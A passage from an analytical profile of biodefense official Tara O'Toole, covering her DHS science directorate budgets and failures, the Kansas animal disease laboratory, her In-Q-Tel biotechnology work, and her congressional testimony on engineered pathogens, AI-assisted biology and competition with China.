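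These are good examples of cheap solutions, but searching for existing products is also ordinary market research. The subcommittee's chairman, Dan Lungren, asked in writing how foraging differed from reading journals and going to conferences. The published hearing record contains no reply from O'Toole to that or any other written question. The directorate also began investing in start-ups through In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit she later joined.

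In August 2010 O'Toole reorganized the directorate into four groups and cut the number of people reporting directly to her from 21 to 10. One group worked for first responders, who had no other federal research office devoted to their needs. Its products included a handheld radio that works across several frequency bands, which three manufacturers went on to sell, and a tool that breaks through reinforced concrete much faster than older methods. The group still had far less money than first responders needed. They had listed 11 top needs, and O'Toole told the House hearing that the group could probably address two or three.

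Her profile also credits her with the department's first cybersecurity research division. The Congressional Research Service's *The DHS Directorate of Science and Technology* lists six divisions in fiscal 2009, none named for cybersecurity. The directorate's best-known work in the field was on DNSSEC, a set of security extensions that stops criminals from secretly sending internet users to fake websites. More than 30 top-level domains, such as .com and .uk, had adopted it by late 2011. Earlier administrations had supported the project, so the new division did not start it.

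### The budget, 2010–2013

| Fiscal year | Total appropriation | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about $1.0 billion | about $530 million |
| 2011 | $828 million | $460 million |
| 2012 | $668 million | $266 million |
| 2013 | $838 million, later reduced to $794 million | $425 million after the reduction |

The 2010 figures are estimates calculated from percentages given at the House hearing. The 2013 reduction is about the size of that year's automatic cuts across the government.

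The House had wanted a much deeper cut for fiscal 2012, and its appropriators wrote that the directorate had "not fully justified" the billions it had spent. Representative Bennie Thompson called the House plan a 52 percent cut, from $827 million to $398 million, but the lower figure left out management costs. On a like-for-like basis, the cut was about 42 percent.

A budget of $398 million would still have been devastating, because the directorate had to keep its laboratories running whatever happened to its research. O'Toole said that more than half of the money would go to laboratories and other fixed commitments, leaving $106 million. After closing projects and paying existing bills, she would have had $45 million for new technology, about what she was already spending on aviation security alone.

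The final budget was less severe, but O'Toole said it still cut research by 43 percent and ended more than 100 projects. The directorate used the yearly scores to decide what to keep, and concentrated on cybersecurity, biodefense, first responders and detecting explosives in aviation. Border and cargo security were not among these areas, although the border agency was one of the directorate's main customers.

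O'Toole's profile says Congress gave the directorate a 25 percent increase in 2013, "affirming S&T's value to homeland security." That figure is correct for the original appropriation, which rose from $668 million to $838 million. After the reduction, the increase was 19 percent. Congress had also given slightly more than the $831.5 million the administration requested, which suggests some confidence in her. But the profile leaves out that the increase mostly restored money Congress had cut earlier. Even the original 2013 appropriation was only 1 percent above the 2011 level and well below that of 2010.

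### Outside judgments

The directorate's most embarrassing failure was in O'Toole's own field. It had spent tens of millions of dollars on a detector for BioWatch, the department's system for finding dangerous germs in the air. According to a written question from Representative Laura Richardson, O'Toole had called the company developing it a "success story" in February 2010. The department's Office of Health Affairs, which ran BioWatch, then tested and rejected the detector. O'Toole told the House hearing that research is risky and that Health Affairs was right to test before buying. David Maurer of GAO, the congressional audit office, agreed about the testing. But the researchers and the eventual user belonged to the same department, and closer contact between them might have exposed the problem before the directorate spent so much.

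The directorate did better when it advised others on their purchases. It helped the border agency compare alternatives to SBInet, the troubled "virtual fence" on the Mexican border, and the resulting recommendation was to end SBInet. GAO was broadly satisfied with the directorate's oversight of equipment testing but found gaps in the directorate's records. Eight of the 11 programs GAO examined had hired testers, but the directorate had documented its approval of the testers for only three of them.

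Coordination was a larger weakness. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2012) found that DHS did not know how much its agencies spent on research and had no policy defining what research was. Shea reported GAO's estimate that the directorate accounted for 31 percent of the department's research commitments in fiscal 2011. O'Toole could not fix this alone, because the law let other agencies run their own projects and GAO addressed its recommendations to the Secretary. HSToday described a later GAO review that found the directorate had strengthened its coordination, but the review covered 2010 to 2017, and O'Toole was there for less than half of that period.

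Lungren also asked about the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, a laboratory under O'Toole that studies biological threats and analyzes evidence from suspected attacks. It cost about $30 million a year. Its building was new but had unused space and severe corrosion in pipes that had never carried anything. Its forensic unit did about $76,000 of casework a year but cost $3.1 million to keep ready. The low caseload is easier to defend than the corrosion, because a country needs such a unit in place before an attack.

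### The animal disease laboratory in Kansas

Since 1954 the government had studied foreign livestock diseases on Plum Island, off Long Island. The buildings were wearing out and lacked biosafety level 4 containment, the strictest grade, which researchers need to study the most dangerous diseases that animals share with people. No U.S. laboratory could do such work on large animals. O'Toole also pointed to Britain's 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which cost an estimated $11 billion and led to the deaths of over six million animals.

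By the time she was nominated, DHS had chosen to build the replacement, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, beside Kansas State University in Manhattan, Kansas. Senator Jon Tester of Montana asked her why anyone would move foot-and-mouth virus from an island to cattle country. The department had written in its environmental study that the Kansas site offered "a significant opportunity" for infected wildlife and insects to spread disease.

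O'Toole answered that a modern laboratory could contain the virus and that Kansas offered nearby veterinary and agricultural schools. She added that after a release anywhere, even on Plum Island, the whole country would lose its disease-free status and, with it, export markets. Tester accepted this but said he was worried about the spread itself. His argument was stronger, because an outbreak among Kansas cattle would probably kill far more animals than one confined to the island. O'Toole promised to take "a hard look."

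The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the department's risk assessment in 2010. It reported that the department's figures implied a nearly 70 percent chance over 50 years, or roughly 2.4 percent a year, that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

DHS strengthened the design and in 2012 recalculated the 50-year risk as 0.11 percent, or about 1 in 45,000 a year. A second Research Council committee found the new assessment better but thought the estimate was too low, partly because it assumed that laboratory workers would make very few mistakes. Tester had made the same point about human error three years earlier.

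In her March 2012 testimony, O'Toole cited the 2010 review in a note as one of several studies supporting a new laboratory, but did not mention the 70 percent figure. She asked the Academies to examine whether the country still needed the facility, and to compare it with a smaller version and with keeping Plum Island while using foreign laboratories. She excluded the choice of site from that study. In July, the panel reported that the country did need a large-animal laboratory of this kind, and that either the full design or a smaller one linked to other laboratories could work.

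Money was the other obstacle. Construction estimates had risen by more than 30 percent, and Congress provided only $50 million of the $150 million requested for fiscal 2012. In O'Toole's last budget request, for fiscal 2014, the administration asked for $714 million. Congress did not grant the full amount, but the directorate's laboratory funding rose from $158 million to $548 million, so her profile is right to give her some credit for getting construction started.

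The facility eventually cost about $1.25 billion. DHS handed it over to the Department of Agriculture, which formally opened it in May 2023. Scientists still needed separate federal approval to bring in live foot-and-mouth virus, and the plan was to keep Plum Island running while its work moved to Kansas in stages.

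## In-Q-Tel and the case for biotechnology as national security, from 2014

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel (IQT) in 1999 to gain access to technology that start-ups were developing for commercial customers. The Washington Times' *Inside In-Q-Tel* describes it as essentially a venture capital firm under the CIA's purview, though it is a nonprofit and by 2019 was investing for nine national security agencies. IQT looks for companies whose products might meet an agency's needs, takes a small stake alongside private investors, and often pays the company to adapt the product for government use.

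O'Toole explained why agencies need such a go-between in an April 2020 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one of the hosts of Dark Winter. The transcript is titled *Synthetic Biology and National Security*. A start-up spends cash quickly until it has something to sell, while a typical government contract takes months or years to put together. Officials are also too busy to survey every small company and judge which have both a new idea and a sound business.

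O'Toole joined In-Q-Tel in 2014 to lead its biotechnology work. She was still a senior fellow there when she testified to a House committee on March 7, 2024, the latest date for which her position is confirmed.

### B.Next and In-Q-Tel's investments

O'Toole's unit at In-Q-Tel was B.Next. *Tara O'Toole, M.D*, a 2020 biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes the unit's purpose as finding and speeding up technologies to detect, manage and end epidemics, whether natural or deliberate. A CNAS biography written after August 2021 adds the much wider field of biotechnologies relevant to national security.

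One project compared American and Chinese abilities in synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms to give them new functions. O'Toole told senators in 2019 that "we" had done it, presumably meaning In-Q-Tel. The team mapped the science and technology needed to use organisms for manufacturing. American companies were working across all these areas, while China was building up from the basic infrastructure, on a large scale. O'Toole also wrote a paper, *Building an Effective Defense Against Biological Threats*, about using biotechnology and digital tools to detect and manage outbreaks.

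In-Q-Tel's investments are harder to connect with B.Next. *Harnessing Bioconvergence for U.S. Manufacturing Security and Sustainability*, an In-Q-Tel paper, lists Prolific Machines and Cauldron, which work on larger-scale biological manufacturing, as portfolio companies. O'Toole later asked Congress to spend more on biomanufacturing, which could help companies her employer had invested in. Ginkgo Bioworks, a synthetic biology company, paid for the CSIS series in which she spoke, and its chief executive, Jason Kelly, testified alongside her in 2024. In-Q-Tel has no shareholders who would profit, and its investments gave O'Toole a close view of the industry, but they are also a reason to check her market forecasts against other evidence.

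### The argument of 2019

On November 20, 2019, O'Toole appeared at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on biological threats with Thomas Inglesby, her former colleague, and Julie Gerberding, a former head of the CDC. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, said the committee had not held one on the subject for 20 years. The committee published the record as *Biological Threats to United States National Security* (2020).

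The written statement by O'Toole (2019), in *Testimony of Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH*, sets out an argument with five steps:

1. Biology is becoming programmable, because scientists can read, write and edit DNA.
2. AI will improve all three abilities.
3. Many more people will therefore be able to make new pathogens, especially as ordinary industries adopt the same tools.
4. Stockpiles of vaccines and drugs are expensive and will always be inadequate, which matters most when the pathogen is new.
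5. The country must therefore be able to design and make medical countermeasures during an epidemic, fast enough to affect its course.

O'Toole explained the role of AI in answer to a question from Ernst. To learn what a gene does, researchers compare many genomes and look for differences, such as a gene that sick people lack. A bigger library of genomes makes the comparison more useful, and AI can search it faster and more accurately. Researchers can then try a change, see what happens and try again. When Ernst asked how well the Defense Department was using AI for biodefense, O'Toole said, "I do not think they have thought about it yet."

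The term "programmable" makes biology sound more predictable than it was. O'Toole acknowledged in the CSIS talk that synthetic biology was still in development and that writing long strands of DNA was slower and more expensive than reading them. In *The Biorevolution*, O'Toole (2023) wrote that the first human genome took 13 years and more than $3 billion to sequence, and that by then the best machines could sequence one in less than a day for under $1,000. She gave no comparable figures for writing DNA. Her 2019 claim that reading, writing and editing were all improving faster than Moore's Law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, is therefore best supported for reading.

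Although she criticized stockpiles, her Hopkins center had campaigned for one against smallpox, a known disease with an existing vaccine. Nobody can store a vaccine for a disease that does not yet exist. She also wanted cheap tests that people could use at home, like pregnancy tests, and similar ones for farms. During an outbreak of African swine fever, for example, a farmer could find out which pigs were sick, and officials would not have to kill every pig within a certain radius.

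Fast design of countermeasures would still depend on a stockpile of ordinary supplies, as one of her own examples shows. She told the senators that vaccinating every American during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic would have taken four years' worth of needles. Needles are easy to store and work with any injected vaccine. Gerberding said at the same hearing that the national stockpile was an important asset that needed re-examination.

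### COVID-19 as a test

In her CSIS talk, O'Toole said the pandemic had proved that the country could not rely on stockpiles. She was right about vaccines and tests for a new virus, but hospitals were also short of masks and gowns, which a larger stockpile could have supplied.

She was most concerned about tests. She doubted that the big commercial manufacturers could catch up with demand, and she wanted the government to decide which kinds of test it needed, then push to get them made. She thought the technology for quick tests already existed but the market had failed to deliver it.

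She also mentioned a 2014 prediction by the synthetic biologist Ron Weiss that using RNA to carry new instructions into cells would be a turning point for the field. Moderna's vaccine, then in development, would test that prediction. Both it and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine worked, which is the best evidence for the last step of her argument. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but Americans outside clinical trials could not get it until December. Trials and production took up nearly all of that time. O'Toole had asked for faster manufacturing as well as faster design, but she said much less about how to shorten trials safely.

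### Are biological weapons as deadly as nuclear ones?

In 2019 O'Toole wrote that secret American tests during the Cold War had shown that biological weapons have "the large area coverage and lethality of nuclear weapons." At CSIS she called them "essentially the equivalent of nukes." She stressed that the United States had achieved this with 1960s technology.

The comparison between biological and nuclear weapons is better supported for area than for deaths. By O'Toole's account, the military tested the biological weapons in all conditions short of war, so nobody measured how many people an attack would kill. Records that the Defense Department released in the early 2000s describe trials with harmless stand-in microbes and some with live agents and monkeys. Such trials can show how large an area a weapon might affect. Estimating deaths in a city requires further assumptions about the weather,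 how many people are indoors and how soon they get treatment. Deaths from a nuclear explosion depend less on these factors, and the explosion also destroys hospitals.

When President Richard Nixon ended the program in 1969, he called the consequences of biological weapons "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable." "Massive" supports O'Toole, but the other two adjectives help explain why a general might not want to use such weapons.

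Some evidence comes from outside the test ranges. In 1979 anthrax escaped by accident from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, so a deliberate attack by a state with a large weapons program could plausibly kill far more. Small groups have had much less success than states with biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its release of anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 is not known to have made anyone ill. CNAS (2024) attributed the limited success of such groups to the complexity of building and using the weapons. It also judged large attacks by states unlikely in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise.

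O'Toole's comparison is therefore reasonable as a worst case for a state that has spent years on development and testing, but she applied it too widely. At the 2019 hearing she said every country could deliver a devastating biological weapon. Inglesby agreed that almost any country could make one if it chose to, but added that the international ban had created a strong taboo.

### Does AI put new pathogens within reach of more people?

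In 2019 O'Toole wrote that AI would help put the deliberate creation of new pathogens "within reach of many more actors." She gave a rather different answer when Gerberding said at the same hearing that "mother nature" was the best terrorist of all. O'Toole replied that this was no longer true, because the capacity to build powerful new weapons was already "widely accessible."

At a hearing in March 2024, Representative Ritchie Torres asked about a future in which AI and biotechnology let anyone, anywhere, make a "perfect pathogen" that was both highly lethal and highly transmissible. O'Toole replied, "I do not think that is a credible near-term nightmare," according to BioCentury's commentary *It's time to get real about U.S. biocompetitiveness*. She was increasingly worried that "doomsday fears" would get in the way of two powerful technologies. She said the country needed biosecurity but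 should concentrate on what it could do today.

The two answers are compatible, because "many more actors" is a weaker claim than "anyone anywhere." Still, the emphasis had reversed while AI improved enormously, and the quoted reply does not explain why. Titus, whose team had written the Defense Department's first biotechnology strategy, shared O'Toole's caution, telling a Senate forum that more evidence was needed to judge the risk of a completely new AI-designed threat.

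Some of the new evidence from 2025 supports her earlier warning. In April, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent on the test. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons.

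The main objection is that answering questions does not require manual skill or practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a paper from February 2026, tested this directly in a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

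Laboratory skill was therefore still a real barrier for beginners in mid-2025. The trial is weaker evidence about people who already have that skill and lack only specialist knowledge, which is what AI supplies best. It also predates the much stronger models of 2026. O'Toole was probably right in 2024 that the "perfect pathogen" available to anyone was not close. But her 2019 warning now looks like the better guide for policy, at least for trained people.

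### From biodefense to competition with China

Three of the four points in O'Toole's written testimony of 2019 concerned biodefense, and the fourth concerned China. In her spoken statement, however, she spent most of her time on the threat of losing the economic competition over biotechnology. She listed it third, after natural epidemics and deliberate attacks, and called it "in some ways worse than the first two."

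O'Toole combined the two subjects in her 2020 talk. She wanted the United States to compete harder with China but warned that the world could not get a COVID-19 vaccine without open scientific collaboration. She began *The Biorevolution* with industry, citing an estimate that biology-based activity made up about 5 percent of the US economy in 2016. She still addressed weapons, and the extracts in The Sociable's *Biorevolution may advance human longevity, but also enable biological attacks & targeted assassinations* (2023) include a warning about covert attacks on people, plants and animals. She also wrote there that neglecting ethics or accidents "could endanger the biotech enterprise," which makes safety partly a condition of commercial success.

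O'Toole and Sarah Sewall, also of In-Q-Tel, complained in an undated Washington Examiner opinion piece that Washington was so absorbed by generative AI that it risked neglecting biotechnology. The piece, *The biorevolution is here, and the US better be prepared to meet it*, called for legal, ethical and security frameworks but did not mention engineered pathogens.

The shift was complete by the hearing of March 2024, when all four points in *Testimony of Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH* (O'Toole, 2024) were about economic strength and competition with China. O'Toole explained why private money would not be enough. About 85 percent of venture capital for biotechnology went to biomedical companies. In-Q-Tel had found that start-ups in other fields, and companies building basic tools that many others could use, had more trouble raising money. Some had turned to foreign state funds, which gave those countries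 access to important technology without paying for the research behind it. O'Toole compared the situation with physics after the Second World War, when the government paid for national laboratories, test ranges and accelerators as well as basic research.

Some of her numbers were weaker. In 2023 she gave McKinsey's estimate of the economic potential as $2–4 trillion, but in 2024 she cited only the top figure. She also cited a forecast that the synthetic biology market would be worth several trillion dollars by 2025. That is hard to believe, and the date may be a misprint. Her own 2023 report valued DNA synthesis, one of the field's basic tools, at $1.3 billion.

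To argue that China was ahead, she relied on an Australian study that ranked it well in front in synthetic biology and biological manufacturing. The study compared countries by their top research papers, so it measured research better than products. It also ranked the United States first in medical countermeasures, the field that had mattered most to her in 2019.

O'Toole asked Congress for:

- full funding of the science programs in the CHIPS and Science Act;
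- a network of regional biofoundries, shared facilities for developing biological manufacturing;
- cheaper production of gene therapies;
- national infrastructure and standards for biological data;
- secure supplies of essential drugs and medical equipment;
- large projects to sequence animals and food crops and to find biological markers of disease.

None of these proposals addressed misuse. The drug supplies would help in an epidemic, but she proposed no checks on orders for synthetic DNA, no rules for dangerous research and no new security for laboratories. She could have raised the subject. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Growing Stakes* (2024), shows that Kelly made biosecurity one of his three topics and described testing wastewater from international flights for viruses.

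The omission is a problem for O'Toole's own argument, because she had said in 2019 that a growing biotechnology industry would give more people the means to make pathogens. On that reasoning, more biofoundries and bigger genetic databases would raise the risk unless safeguards grew with them. The Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* (2025) offers a possible defense, which is that losing leadership in biotechnology would itself make the country less secure, and that leadership helps dissuade others from causing harm. O'Toole made a similar point about data, telling the committee that whoever built the best databases could set the standards. But a leading country still has to decide what its rules on pathogens should be. Inglesby had warned in 2019 that the United States was setting a poor example by funding research meant to make pathogens more dangerous.

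O'Toole was more measured about China than the politicians questioning her. Committee members talked about superhuman soldiers and mind-reading software. She agreed that public money should not go to Chinese companies that worked with the military, and said one had to assume that every Chinese company had links to the Communist Party. But she was more troubled that BGI, a Chinese genomics company, was building the world's largest genome library while the United States was not. "Shame on us," she said. She also wrote that much of China's effort went into feeding its own people and treating their illnesses, and that bans alone would not protect the American industry.

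### The CNAS task force and later statements

O'Toole is a member of the BioTech Task Force at CNAS. The think tank published its main report on biotechnology, *Biopower*, by Vivek Chilukuri and Hannah Kelley, on January 15, 2025. The report cites *The Biorevolution* and makes a similar case for public investment, including at least $20 billion in new federal money. It also proposes an international summit on biotechnology safety and a public declaration of which kinds of research and applications the United States considers unacceptable, neither of which was on O'Toole's 2024 list. Her membership links her to the project but does not show that she backed each proposal.

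In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, created by Congress, made much the same argument about China. In its *Executive Summary*, the commission also asked what would happen if an adversary engineered pathogens and used them against the United States.

CNAS lists O'Toole as a speaker at an undated online event on the state of the US bioeconomy. No dated public statement by her after March 2024 has been found, so her reply to Torres is her latest known position on AI and engineered pathogens.
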